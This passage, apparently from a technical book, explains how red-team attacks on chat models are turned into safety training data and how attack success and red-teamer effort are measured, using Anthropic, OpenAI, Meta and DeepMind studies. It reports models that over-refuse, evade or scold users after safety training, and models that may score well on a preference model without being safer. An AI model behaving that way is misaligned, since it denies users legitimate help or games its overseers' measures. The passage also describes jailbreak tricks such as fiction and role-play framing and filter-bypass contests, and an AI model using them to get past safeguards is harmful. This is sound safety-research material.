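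Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried this at Anthropic. They started with 42,496 prompts that people had written in the company's earlier red teaming. A pretrained model, shown a few examples, wrote another 140,335, for a total of 182,831. The team also wrote 16 principles, mostly variations on the instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The first phase turned the attacks into example answers:

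1. A model trained only to be helpful replied to an attack. In the paper's illustration, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose.
2. The team instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its reply. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The team instructed it to rewrite the reply. The new version advised against the idea and mentioned the legal risk.
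4. The model repeated the critique and the rewriting, each time under a principle drawn at random, until it had four revisions for each attack.
5. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, together with ordinary helpful replies.

Revising each of 182,831 replies four times produces about 731,000 safe examples, compared with the few thousand that Meta's annotators wrote by hand. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were generally still less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes improved the reply further.

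The second phase replaced human comparisons for harmlessness with AI-generated ones. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each attack. A separate model then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, the two replies and one of 16 principles for choosing between them. The team used the probabilities this model gave to the replies as the label, for example 80% for reply A and 20% for reply B. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The team then trained a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

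A label of 80% calls for a slightly different loss from a plain choice. With p as the probability given to reply A, and the gap as A's score minus B's, it is:

loss = −p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap)

The loss is smallest when σ(gap) equals p. For p = 0.8, the best gap is about 1.4 points, and a larger gap raises the loss. When the label is a plain choice, p is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Labels with p below 1 therefore keep the reward model from becoming overconfident. The team got much better results with them than with all-or-nothing labels.

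The benefit disappeared when the judging model reasoned in writing before it answered, because it then usually gave one option a probability close to 1. The team therefore forced every label into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the best gap to about 0.4. Without the limit, the chat model learned to give more extreme replies.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than Anthropic's earlier ones, which had learned from human labels. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, because the team told these crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one. The workers who labelled the older data had tended to reward evasion, so part of the improvement may come from the better instruction rather than the change of judge. With too much training, some models scolded users or ended their replies to most attacks with reassurances such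 as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The abstract of *Constitutional AI* accurately describes the method as working without human labels for harmful outputs, but people still wrote the principles, the helpfulness labels and 42,496 of the red-team prompts. The team also used those prompts as the basis for further ones. For reinforcement learning, it had a model generate another 491,142, which brought the total to 673,973, about 6% of them written by people. The experiments did not test how well a model's attacks can stand in for a person's.

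### Rule-based rewards for GPT-4

OpenAI found that after ordinary training with human feedback, GPT-4 was still easy to prompt into unwanted behavior where the instructions given to workers had been vague, and was too cautious elsewhere. OpenAI added a second source of reward, the rule-based reward model, which was GPT-4 itself with instructions to classify a reply, not a separate model trained on comparisons.

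The classifier received a set of written rules, the reply and sometimes the prompt. It then placed the reply in a category, such as a refusal in the style OpenAI wanted, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe answer. One set of rules even distinguished a bare apology from a refusal that gave reasons. OpenAI rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to requests that it knew to be safe.

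OpenAI then had to combine this signal with the ordinary reward model, which sometimes scored the wrong reply higher. In an invented example, the reward model scores detailed bomb instructions at 2 and a refusal at 0.5, while the classifier scores them at −1 and +1. Training multiplies the classifier's score by a weight, w, and adds it to the reward model's score. The refusal wins only if 0.5 + w is greater than 2 − w, which means w must be above 0.75. OpenAI calculated weights to reverse such rankings and also rewrote some of the comparison data that conflicted with its rules.

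Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's products who had consented to this use. OpenAI added prompts from red teamers, prompts written by models, and prompts from existing datasets. It also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. One recorded attack could therefore produce training examples for both refusing and answering.

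### Context distillation for Llama 2

Meta used context distillation to train Llama 2 on attacks without needing annotators to write the safe replies. It placed a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before each attack, which made the model's reply safer. It then fine-tuned the model on these replies with the sentence removed, so that the model would behave as if the sentence were always there.

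Because annotators had marked each attack with its risk category, Meta could add instructions specific to that category. For misinformation attacks, Meta told the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and suggest further reading. One test prompt asked for a silly guide to persuading someone that the moon landing was fake. With the general sentence, the model refused and added a remark about scientific evidence. With the specific instructions, it said more about checking facts and credible sources. The safety reward model gave higher scores to replies written with the specific instructions.

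The added sentence also tended to make replies vague and full of general warnings when the model had already handled an attack well. It caused more refusals on harmless prompts, so Meta used the method only on attacks. For each attack, Meta had the safety reward model score the replies generated with and without the sentence, and kept the new reply only if it scored higher.

This check is sensible, but it limits what Meta's evidence for the method can show. Meta used the safety reward model both to select replies and to measure whether they had improved, so the scores were bound to rise. If the model had a flaw, such as scoring long warnings too highly, Meta would have selected replies with long warnings and counted them as an improvement.

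### Findings as a guide to new data

Sometimes a red teamer's discovery matters more than the transcript because it shows developers what additional data to collect. An expert testing an early version of GPT-4 described, in everyday language, a procedure for making a dangerous chemical at home, and the model supplied the steps and a chemical scheme. In response, OpenAI collected additional data to improve GPT-4's refusals of requests about dangerous chemicals in general. The released version refused the expert's prompt.

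This approach requires deciding what category each attack belongs to. The butler's letter could be classed as a letter, as fiction, or as any text with a place for a name. If the publisher collects only letters, the acrostic poem will still get past the chatbot. If it collects every kind of fiction, the chatbot may refuse more requests for stories, which is a problem for a publisher. Training directly on the transcript avoids this decision but teaches a narrower lesson.

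Red teamers tested whether GPT-4o would identify people, among other subjects, and their findings sometimes guided the creation of synthetic training data. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify a speaker by voice but still name the source of a famous quotation. If an unknown person recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should answer Abraham Lincoln, but it should not name a celebrity who says something ordinary. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers rose from 70% to 83%. OpenAI did not publish whether any of the training data for this behaviour came from red teamers' conversations.

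For Llama 3, Meta's data vendors wrote many of the adversarial prompts. Meta also altered existing prompts to follow newly discovered attack methods and used models to generate others. Red teaming could also reveal where data was missing. For example, when red teamers got forbidden output in less widely used languages, Meta offered a lack of safety training data in those languages as one explanation.

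Meta added red-team conversations to Llama 2's training data. After each exercise, it also analysed the length of the conversations and the risks they covered, and used the general lessons to guide further safety training.

### How much of the data comes from red teamers

Developers seldom publish enough to answer this question. The most complete figures are for the older models:

| Model or method | Published quantities | Share written by human attackers |
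|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 models | 44,000 red-team comparisons and 118,000 for helpfulness | All of the red-team comparisons |
| Constitutional AI | 182,831 red-team prompts in the first phase, 673,973 in reinforcement learning | 23%, then 6% |
| Llama 2 | A few thousand safe example answers; 1,418,091 comparisons for safety and helpfulness together | Not given for the red-team exercises |
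| GPT-4 | None for safety data | Not given |
| GPT-4o | None for safety data | Not given |

In a Llama 2 experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed and trained six versions of the model with different amounts of safety data, from none to the full set of about 0.1 million. Safety data made up around a tenth of the largest mixture. As the amount increased, average safety scores rose and helpfulness scores stayed level, but wrongful refusals became more common. These scores, too, came from Meta's own reward models. Meta did not divide its 1.4 million comparisons in the same ratio as the data in this experiment.

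Even an exact count of Llama 2's safety data would not show how much its red team contributed, because ordinary annotators also wrote attacks and Meta did not publish how many conversations from the red-team exercises it used. If there were 1,000 of them among 100,000 safety samples, they would make up 1% of the safety data and 0.1% of the whole mixture. They could still matter more than their number implies, because the pairwise loss gives the most weight to cases that the reward model gets wrong, and a red teamer's job is to find such cases. Measuring that effect would require training two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the red-team conversations.

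## Violations per red-teamer hour

After each round, a developer needs to know whether the new checkpoint is harder to break than the old one. For Llama 2, Meta measured how quickly its red teamers succeeded. Its measure, γ (the Greek letter gamma), is the average number of prompts drawing a violation that one person creates in an hour:

γ = violating prompts created ÷ (people × hours each)

If ten people attack a checkpoint for two hours each and together write 36 prompts that draw violations, γ is 36 ÷ 20, or 1.8. Touvron and colleagues call γ the model's "robustness", which is confusing because a higher γ means a less robust model.

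The formula does not count failed attempts, so a red teamer who sends 60 prompts in an hour and succeeds with 3% of them contributes as much to γ as one who sends two and succeeds 90% of the time. The second red teamer's attack success rate would be 30 times higher.

The formula also gives every violation the same weight, so it treats ten separate weaknesses like one weakness exploited ten times. Meta's red teamers found that asking an early version of the model for a song, story or poem reliably produced content that it otherwise withheld. A red teamer can repeat such a trick on many topics, and each success adds to the count. Once training stops the trick from working, γ may drop sharply even though the model has lost only one weakness. Counting the trick many times is partly reasonable, since a trick that works on many topics is also the most useful kind to a real attacker.

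### From 1.8 to 0.45

Meta published γ for only one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Its γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over "several" rounds of red teaming and refinement. Meta gave no values for the rounds in between, so readers cannot tell whether most of the improvement came at once or whether the last round still helped.

The average working time per success is 60/γ minutes, which rose from about 33 minutes to about 133. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−γt). For one hour, that chance fell from 83% to 36%. Four hours of work on the later version gave the same 83% chance as one hour on the earlier version. Training slowed attacks, but an average member of Meta's red team could still expect several successes in a working day.

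### How precise the fourfold fall is

Meta did not publish the hours or the number of violations behind either figure, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the fall might be due to chance. A calculation with hypothetical hours can still show how much the answer depends on them.

The usual starting point is a Poisson model, which assumes that violations turn up independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the expected number is 36, the actual number will typically differ from it by about 6, the square root of 36. If the expected number is 9, the typical difference is 3. For two rounds of equal length that produce a and b violations, an approximate 95% interval for the true ratio between the rates is:

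(a ÷ b) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

| Invented person-hours per round | Violations in the first and last rounds | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 and 9 | 1.9-fold to 8.3-fold |
| 100 | 180 and 45 | 2.9-fold to 5.5-fold |
| 500 | 900 and 225 | 3.5-fold to 4.6-fold |

If each round had 20 person-hours, Meta's figures would be compatible with anything from a near halving of the rate to an eightfold reduction. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller count, so measuring progress takes more person-hours as the model improves. If another series of rounds cut γ fourfold again, from 0.45 to about 0.11, finding 36 violations in the first round and 9 in the last would take 80 person-hours per round instead of 20.

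Some evidence for the Poisson model comes from computer security. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from experiments in which people broke into computer systems. They divided the process into a learning phase, a phase of standard attacks and an "innovative" phase in which attackers have to invent something new. During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as the Poisson model predicts. They expected success to be less likely in the other two phases, so a constant rate describes a whole campaign poorly.

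Differences between people widen the interval further. If a few people produce most of the violations, much as a minority of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced most of the attacks in 2022, the total depends heavily on whether those people take part. If this makes the variance of the counts three times as large as under the Poisson model, the interval for 20 person-hours widens from 1.9–8.3 to about 1.1–14. For the same reason, results from 50 people working two hours each are more representative of red teamers in general than results from two people working 50 hours each.

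### How γ can change while the model stays the same

More hours reduce the effect of luck, but they do nothing about differences in how the developer ran the rounds. In each of these invented cases, γ starts at 1.8 and the red teamers attack the same checkpoint throughout:

| What differs | Assumption | Change between rounds | New γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Skilled attackers find 3 violations an hour, novices 0.6 | The skilled share falls from half to a tenth | 0.84 |
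| Learning | People find nothing in their first hour and 3.6 an hour after that | Sessions grow from two hours to four | 2.7 |
| Fatigue | People find 1.8 an hour for three hours, then 0.6 | Sessions grow from three hours to six | 1.2 |
| Targets | Easy topics yield 2.7 an hour, hard ones 0.9 | The share of time on easy topics falls from half to a tenth | 1.08 |
| Rules | A third of violations are missing disclaimers | The developer stops requiring disclaimers | 1.2 |
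| Pace | 6% of prompts succeed | A slower interface cuts prompts from 30 an hour to 15 | 0.9 |

Learning raises γ, and fatigue lowers it. The other changes can raise or lower it. More skilled attackers, easier topics, stricter rules or a faster interface would raise γ and make an unchanged model look worse.

The change in skill alone lowers γ more than halfway from 1.8 to Meta's final figure of 0.45. Training would then have to reduce the rate by a factor of only 1.9 to account for the rest. Meta does not state whether the same people attacked the first and last versions.

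Skill also matters when the attackers are models. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and the gap in general ability between attacker and target predicted the success rate well. These results suggest that any fixed attacker, including a human, will become less effective as targets become more capable. A fall in γ from one generation of models to the next could therefore partly reflect greater general ability rather than better safety training.

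Red-teamers can take days to learn how to get past a defense. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public contest to get past filters of that name, which guarded a Claude model against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, then four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may owe as much to money as to practice. A five-day contest would have recorded no successes against the same filters.

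Low motivation can also lower γ. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, warn that red teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Employees who own shares in the developer may also be reluctant to find problems that would delay a launch. In both cases the model looks safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for success and dropping those who perform much worse than the rest. A developer who adopted these measures halfway through a cycle would probably see γ rise.

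The rate at which red teamers find violations depends partly on what they target. In an earlier test of Anthropic's filters, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave red teamers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the submitted reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute also explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Llama 2 had relatively more violations in unqualified advice than in Meta's other risk categories. If Meta's red teamers had spent less time on advice and more on crime in the later rounds, γ would probably have fallen for that reason alone.

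Sharma and colleagues also show how the grading standard affects results, because they graded the same reports in two ways. When an answer needed at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards, nine reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. No report had more than five passing answers under the stricter standard, which required the same level of detail as that model's answers.

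The person or program applying fixed rules can still make mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of two systems on which attacks really succeed half the time. A judge that correctly labels 80% of each system's replies can still report success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, if it tends to raise false alarms on the first and miss violations on the second. The problem can be worse for γ than for attack success rates, because false alarms accumulate with every attempt. If a red teamer sends 20 prompts an hour and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe replies, the errors add almost 0.4 to γ, which is nearly as much as Meta's final figure of 0.45. Touvron and colleagues do not specify who decided which prompts counted towards γ.

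At least one of these problems could understate Meta's progress. If many of the same people returned for each round, they would have known more by the end, and the model may have improved more than fourfold. Llama 2 probably improved at least somewhat, since red teamers saw particular tricks stop working and new versions resisted an average of 90% of the successful attacks from the previous exercise. However, the fourfold fall also reflects any changes in the people and their task, and Meta's report does not provide enough information to separate these from the effect of training.

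### Why hours are still worth counting

γ can detect weaknesses that were unknown when the developer designed the test. A fixed set of prompts can show that the detective chatbot no longer signs the butler's letter, but it will not contain the acrostic poem unless someone has already thought of it. A red teamer who sees the letter fail can try the poem next. Each success or failure tells her something about what to try, much as it would for a real attacker.

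Anthropic's staff drew a similar lesson from several generations of filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated tests allow quick improvement, but that relying on them alone can produce a system that does well only on the test cases. It recommends regular human red teaming as well. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to automated attackers. It accepts that fixed tests make comparison easier, but also measures how many unique, confirmed vulnerabilities an attacker finds per unit of time. Counting only unique vulnerabilities would fix one of γ's weaknesses, because repeating a single trick would no longer raise the score.

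Time is also a meaningful unit because it reflects how much effort an attack takes. If the practical aim of safety training is to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, as Microsoft's red team argues, a developer needs to measure that effort. The violation rate on a fixed set of prompts leaves out the work of writing them.

γ also counts the hours of people who found nothing. This may seem obvious, but an average of the time that successful attackers needed leaves those hours out, and the difference can be enormous. During about 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newest filters, as Cunningham and colleagues report, one person found one serious weakness after 30 hours of work. The successful attacker's time was 30 hours, but the red team as a whole spent 1,736 hours per finding.

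### Later measures of time and effort

The most detailed later figures come from Anthropic's work on filters. They do not show how red-team training affects a chat model, because the filters around the model do most of the blocking. Anthropic also defined success much more strictly than Meta. Meta counted one bad reply as a violation, while Anthropic looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field.

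In the test by Sharma and colleagues, 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. The team estimated from usage logs that participants worked a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrated the estimate against self-reported hours, and warned that this may have made the total too high.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours. Under the Poisson model, the 95% upper limit on the true rate after no successes is about 3 divided by the hours, or one per 1,600 hours. With the lower estimate of 3,242 hours, the limit is one per 1,100. If the nine reports with answers to more than six questions at the lower standard had counted as successes, the observed rate would have been about one per 520 hours.

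The public contest a few months later ended with one universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates the effort at about 3,700 hours by 339 people, but this counts only participants who passed at least one level. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours in total. The rate is about one success per 3,700 hours or less than one per 10,000, depending on who counts as a red teamer. The smaller group is a better guide to skilled attackers, but selecting people by their results excludes many unsuccessful hours, which raises the rate.

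Cunningham and colleagues mainly use findings per query instead of per hour, because their systems received different amounts of red teaming. They define a high-risk finding as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| Filter system | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate filters for prompts and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
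| One filter that reads the reply together with the prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The rate falls by a factor of 3.7 from the first system to the last, almost as much as Llama 2's γ. Cunningham and colleagues published the counts, so readers can estimate the uncertainty in this factor. The formula used earlier, adjusted for the different numbers of queries, gives an interval from about 0.5 to 28. This interval is only rough because one of the counts is 1, but the data are clearly consistent with the two systems being equally strong.

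For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and the grading criteria. Higher rewards and more information should help attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement, but the new questions could have shifted the result in either direction. Results also depended on the attackers' skill. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

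The choice of unit can also change the ranking. The second and third systems have almost the same rate per query, but successful attackers took less time on average to find a high-risk weakness in the two-stage version (33 hours) than in the single filter that came before it. The older system therefore looks stronger when measured by time.

OpenAI measured effort in attempts when it tested its reasoning model o1-preview. According to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 red teamers attacked the model at five settings, each with a different amount of computation for reasoning, until they had 20 effective prompts for each setting. OpenAI recorded the average number of attempts per violation. Because this test concerned the model's own refusals, it is closer to Meta's than the tests of filters are. Counting attempts removes the effect of a slow interface, but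 it counts a prompt that took a minute to write the same as one that took an afternoon.

Other measures of effort use money or difficulty. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollar cost of jailbreaking each of four models under identical conditions. A draft severity scale from Anthropic gives its lowest discoverability score to jailbreaks that take months of specialist work. Both allow for the possibility that an attacker pays more for an hour of an expert's time than for a novice's.

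### Making γ comparable between rounds

The simplest improvement would be to publish the number of violations, the number of people and their total hours for every round. Readers could then calculate an interval like those above. Anonymized figures for each red teamer would also show whether a few people found most of the violations.

A narrow interval is of little use if the two rounds measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that developers define exactly what a success rate is meant to measure, check that the rates being compared measure the same thing, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. For γ, this means keeping the topics, rules, session length and pay the same in both rounds. The judge should also not know which version produced a reply, since a judge who expects the new model to be safer may grade it more leniently.

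Clymer and colleagues propose replacing the single average with a curve for each red teamer, showing the total number of harmful requests that person has got the model to fulfil over time. Suppose two people each get four violations in eight hours, so both average 0.5 an hour. One finds a new violation every two hours, while the other finds nothing for seven hours, then discovers a trick and uses it four times in the last hour. The second person now has a method that may work on many more requests, and anyone who learns it can skip the first seven hours.

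A developer can also have the new team attack an old checkpoint, ideally with red teamers randomly assigned to the old and new versions. Suppose the first team found 1.8 violations per hour in the original Llama 2 checkpoint, and the last team found 1.2 per hour in that same checkpoint and 0.45 in the newest one. The change in the team or its working conditions would then account for a factor of 1.5, and the change in the model for a factor of about 2.7. This takes extra hours on a model the developer already knows is weaker, but relatively few, because red teamers find violations in it more quickly.

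## Experiments that report attack success before and after training

In 2022, Anthropic randomly assigned crowdworkers to attack twelve chat models. Only some of the models had been trained on earlier attacks, so the experiment tests whether this training makes a model harder to attack successfully. Other teams have reported much larger improvements, but their experiments rule out other explanations less well.

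### What random, blind assignment adds

In a before-and-after series, one group of people attacks the old version of a model, and another group attacks the new version some weeks later. The change in success rate combines the effect of training with the effect of any differences in the attackers or their task. The fall in Llama 2's γ is an example.

Suppose the publisher of the detective chatbot employs 40 red teamers. Half of them are skilled and get the murderer's name out of the old version in 60% of their attempts, while the other half manage it in 20%. Retraining then cuts everyone's success rate by a quarter, to 45% and 15%. The publisher's result depends on who attacks which version:

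| Old version's attackers | New version's attackers | Old rate | New rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled half | Unskilled half | 60% | 15% | Success falls by three quarters |
| Unskilled half | Skilled half | 20% | 45% | Success more than doubles |
| Random half | The rest | About 40% | About 30% | Success falls by about a quarter |

Only random assignment gives roughly the right answer. It also balances traits the publisher never thought to measure, such as persistence or familiarity with jailbreak forums. One group may still get a few more skilled people than the other, but statisticians can calculate the typical size of these chance differences and include it in the margin of error.

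Blinding means that the attackers do not know which version they are testing. A red teamer who knows that she has the new version may give up sooner because she expects to fail. Blinded attackers can still notice differences in behavior, such as a model declining every request, but they don't know whether that model is the old version, the new one or something else.

Random, blind assignment shows whether training made the model harder for the experiment's participants to attack under the conditions tested. It does not make those participants resemble the people who will misuse the finished product.

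### Twelve models and 324 crowdworkers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan, talked to the model, usually for one to four exchanges, and then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. The dataset contains 38,961 attacks collected between November 2021 and June 2022.

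The twelve models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- The plain model was a pretrained language model with one example conversation in its prompt, which was enough to make it reply like an assistant. It served as the control.
- The prompted model had 14 example conversations in its prompt, in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- The rejection-sampling model was the prompted model with a selection step. It wrote 16 replies to each message, a preference model ranked them, and the attacker saw the two that ranked as least harmful.
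- The reinforcement-trained model started as the prompted model and went through reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the same preference model.

The preference model was trained on attacks against the largest prompted model, so the experiment contains one round of a red-team-then-train cycle. The prompted model is the version before that round, and the rejection-sampling and reinforcement-trained models are two versions after it. Unlike most developers, Anthropic reports attacks on both the earlier and later versions.

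Ganguli and colleagues measured the outcome in two ways. One was the worker's own rating. The other was the preference model's score for the most harmful reply in the conversation. The two measures agree about most of the models but disagree about the reinforcement-trained ones:

| Model type | Workers' own ratings | Preference model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend with size | No trend with size |
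| Prompted | No discernible difference from plain | Little difference from plain, and slightly worse at the largest size |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hard to attack at every size |
| Reinforcement-trained | No clear trend with size | Harder to attack as size increases, level with rejection sampling at the largest size |

Across all models, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. Most ratings were near the ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4.

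### Prompting failed against people

The result for the prompted model surprised the researchers because, in Anthropic's earlier tests, the same kind of prompt had made models less toxic, especially the largest one. Those tests used RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed dataset of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these may be less adversarial than prompts from a person who can read each reply and try something else.

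A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this result. Ratings ran from 0 to 4, so their standard deviation cannot exceed 2, and each of the twelve models received at least 1,151 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error for the difference between the plain and prompted models would be at most about 0.15 points at any model size. A prompt that helped much against these attackers should have produced a larger difference. However, many attacks came from the same people, so they were not fully independent and the true margin is probably wider.

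### The evidence for learning from attacks

Rejection sampling provides the experiment's clearest evidence that recorded attacks are useful. At each size, the rejection-sampling model and the prompted model use the same language model and differ only in the selection step, which relies on a preference model trained on people's judgements of attacks and of helpfulness. Workers who did not know which model they faced found the rejection-sampling model the hardest to break.

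Selecting from 16 replies can greatly reduce how often an attacker sees a harmful one. Suppose that half of the model's possible replies to an attack are harmful, that it draws each reply independently, and that the preference model ranks them perfectly. Both replies the attacker sees will then be harmless more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 25% if the model wrote only two. If 90% of possible replies are harmful, the figures are 49% and 1%. Attackers still got some harmful replies from the real system, so either the preference model ranked some replies wrongly or some attacks made nearly all 16 replies harmful.

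However, the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, so some of their safety came from giving less useful answers. The selection step also resembles a filter more than training, because it leaves the chat model's parameters unchanged.

The evidence for reinforcement learning, which does change the parameters, is more ambiguous. The paper's abstract describes the reinforcement-trained models as harder to red-team as they get larger, but that trend appears in the preference model's scores and not in the workers' ratings. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that good scores were expected by design, since reinforcement learning had trained these models to earn high scores from that preference model.

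Larger models may have become safer in ways that the ratings were too noisy to detect, or they may just have become better at getting high scores from the preference model. The researchers also trained each chat model with a preference model of the same size, so the 52-billion-parameter chat model had a 52-billion-parameter preference model. The trend could partly reflect better training signals from the larger preference models, in which case a small chat model might improve just as much with a large preference model.

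### Accounting for differences between workers

The 50 or so workers behind most of the attacks made roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Pay may have encouraged this, because Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more per hour. Some of them used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another, each starting with a different letter.

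Workers also differed in skill, and because so few people made most of the attacks, one model could by chance face more attacks from skilled workers. Suppose two workers, Ann and Ben, attack two equally safe models, X and Y. Ann's attacks average 3 on the rating scale against either model, and Ben's average 1. If Ann attacks X 40 times and Y 10 times, while Ben does the reverse, X's average rating is 2.6 and Y's is 1.4, so Y looks much safer than X even though it isn't.

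Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression that estimates a separate offset for each person. In words, their equation was:

rating = overall average + worker's offset + effect of the model's type and size + effect of the attack's intended harm + effect of the recruitment platform + random error

In the example, the regression would give Ann an offset of +1 and Ben an offset of −1, and the apparent difference between X and Y would disappear. The term for intended harm accounts for the possibility that some models happened to face more harmful attacks. The researchers estimated intended harm by using the preference model to score the description each worker wrote before the conversation, so the model's replies in that conversation could not have influenced the description. They repeated the analysis with the preference model's harm score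 as the outcome, and the main results held for both outcomes.

The regression uses one offset per worker, which assumes that a good attacker is equally good against every model. It would not account for workers who specialised in tricks that worked only on the reinforcement-trained models. It also has no term for the date. Anthropic needed a large number of attacks on the prompted model before it could train the preference model, so many of those attacks must have come before the rejection-sampling and reinforcement-trained models existed, and they cannot have been randomly assigned among all twelve models.

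If workers had become more skilled by the time they attacked the later models, the experiment understates how much safer those models were, but it overstates the difference if the most effective workers left early. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by comparing only attacks from the period when all twelve models were available.

### How much the ratings can bear

Workers rated their own attacks, and others often disagreed with their ratings. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, 500 on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest reinforcement-trained one. They measured agreement among the four raters, including the attacker, with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers counted only whether a rating was at least 3.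 Among the reviewers alone, kappa on this simpler measure was 0.55.

Such disagreement usually makes differences between models look smaller. If raters correctly recognise 80% of successful attacks and 80% of failed ones, two models with true success rates of 40% and 20% will be reported at 44% and 32%, which shrinks the difference from 20 points to 12. With random, blind assignment, a careless rater is about as likely to judge one model as another, so carelessness alone doesn't favour either. Errors could still differ between models, because an evasive reply may be easier to judge than a long and partly harmful one.

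The results also depend on which attacks the workers thought to try. None asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained on a good deal of Python. Some asked for bomb-making or drug instructions, and the researchers did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the replies. Anthropic's staff found that the reinforcement-trained model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released attacks contain no examples of this technique. Random assignment made the comparison between models fairer, but attackers who knew about role play might have produced a different ranking.

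### Sparrow and its baseline

DeepMind's experiments with Sparrow, a research chatbot that can search the internet for evidence, give a more direct estimate of how much training helped against human attackers. Training on recorded attacks was again only part of the process. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) explains that the team divided good behaviour into separate rules and asked raters about each one. Sparrow's participants had specific rules to apply, such as one against threatening statements and one against pretending to be human, whereas Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined.

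Participants tried to trick the chatbot into breaking the rules, and the team used their conversations to train a rule model to detect replies that break a rule. The team then trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning, using both the rule model and a preference model trained to predict which answers people like. Participants talked to the improved chatbot, and the team added those conversations to the training data.

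DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that participants could still get Sparrow to break a rule 8% of the time after training. The original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often under the same kind of attack, which implies a rate of about 24%.

The team showed its models to participants in round-robin order. As with random assignment, if participants became more skilled during the study, all the models would face the more skilled participants. A change in attackers is therefore unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Participants also held new conversations with each model, so they could adapt when an attack failed.

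However, Sparrow also differs from the original model in other ways, including its preference training and use of evidence, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the attacks. The violation rate also did not fall for some rules, which an average can hide. For example, if the rate fell from 40% to 8% for one rule and stayed at 8% for another, the average would fall from 24% to 8%.

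### Three rounds of Beaver

Giving every version of a model the same prompts also removes differences between attackers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this at Peking University over three rounds of training. The starting point was Alpaca-7B, a chat model built on Meta's first Llama model. Alpaca had learned to follow instructions, often including harmful ones. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

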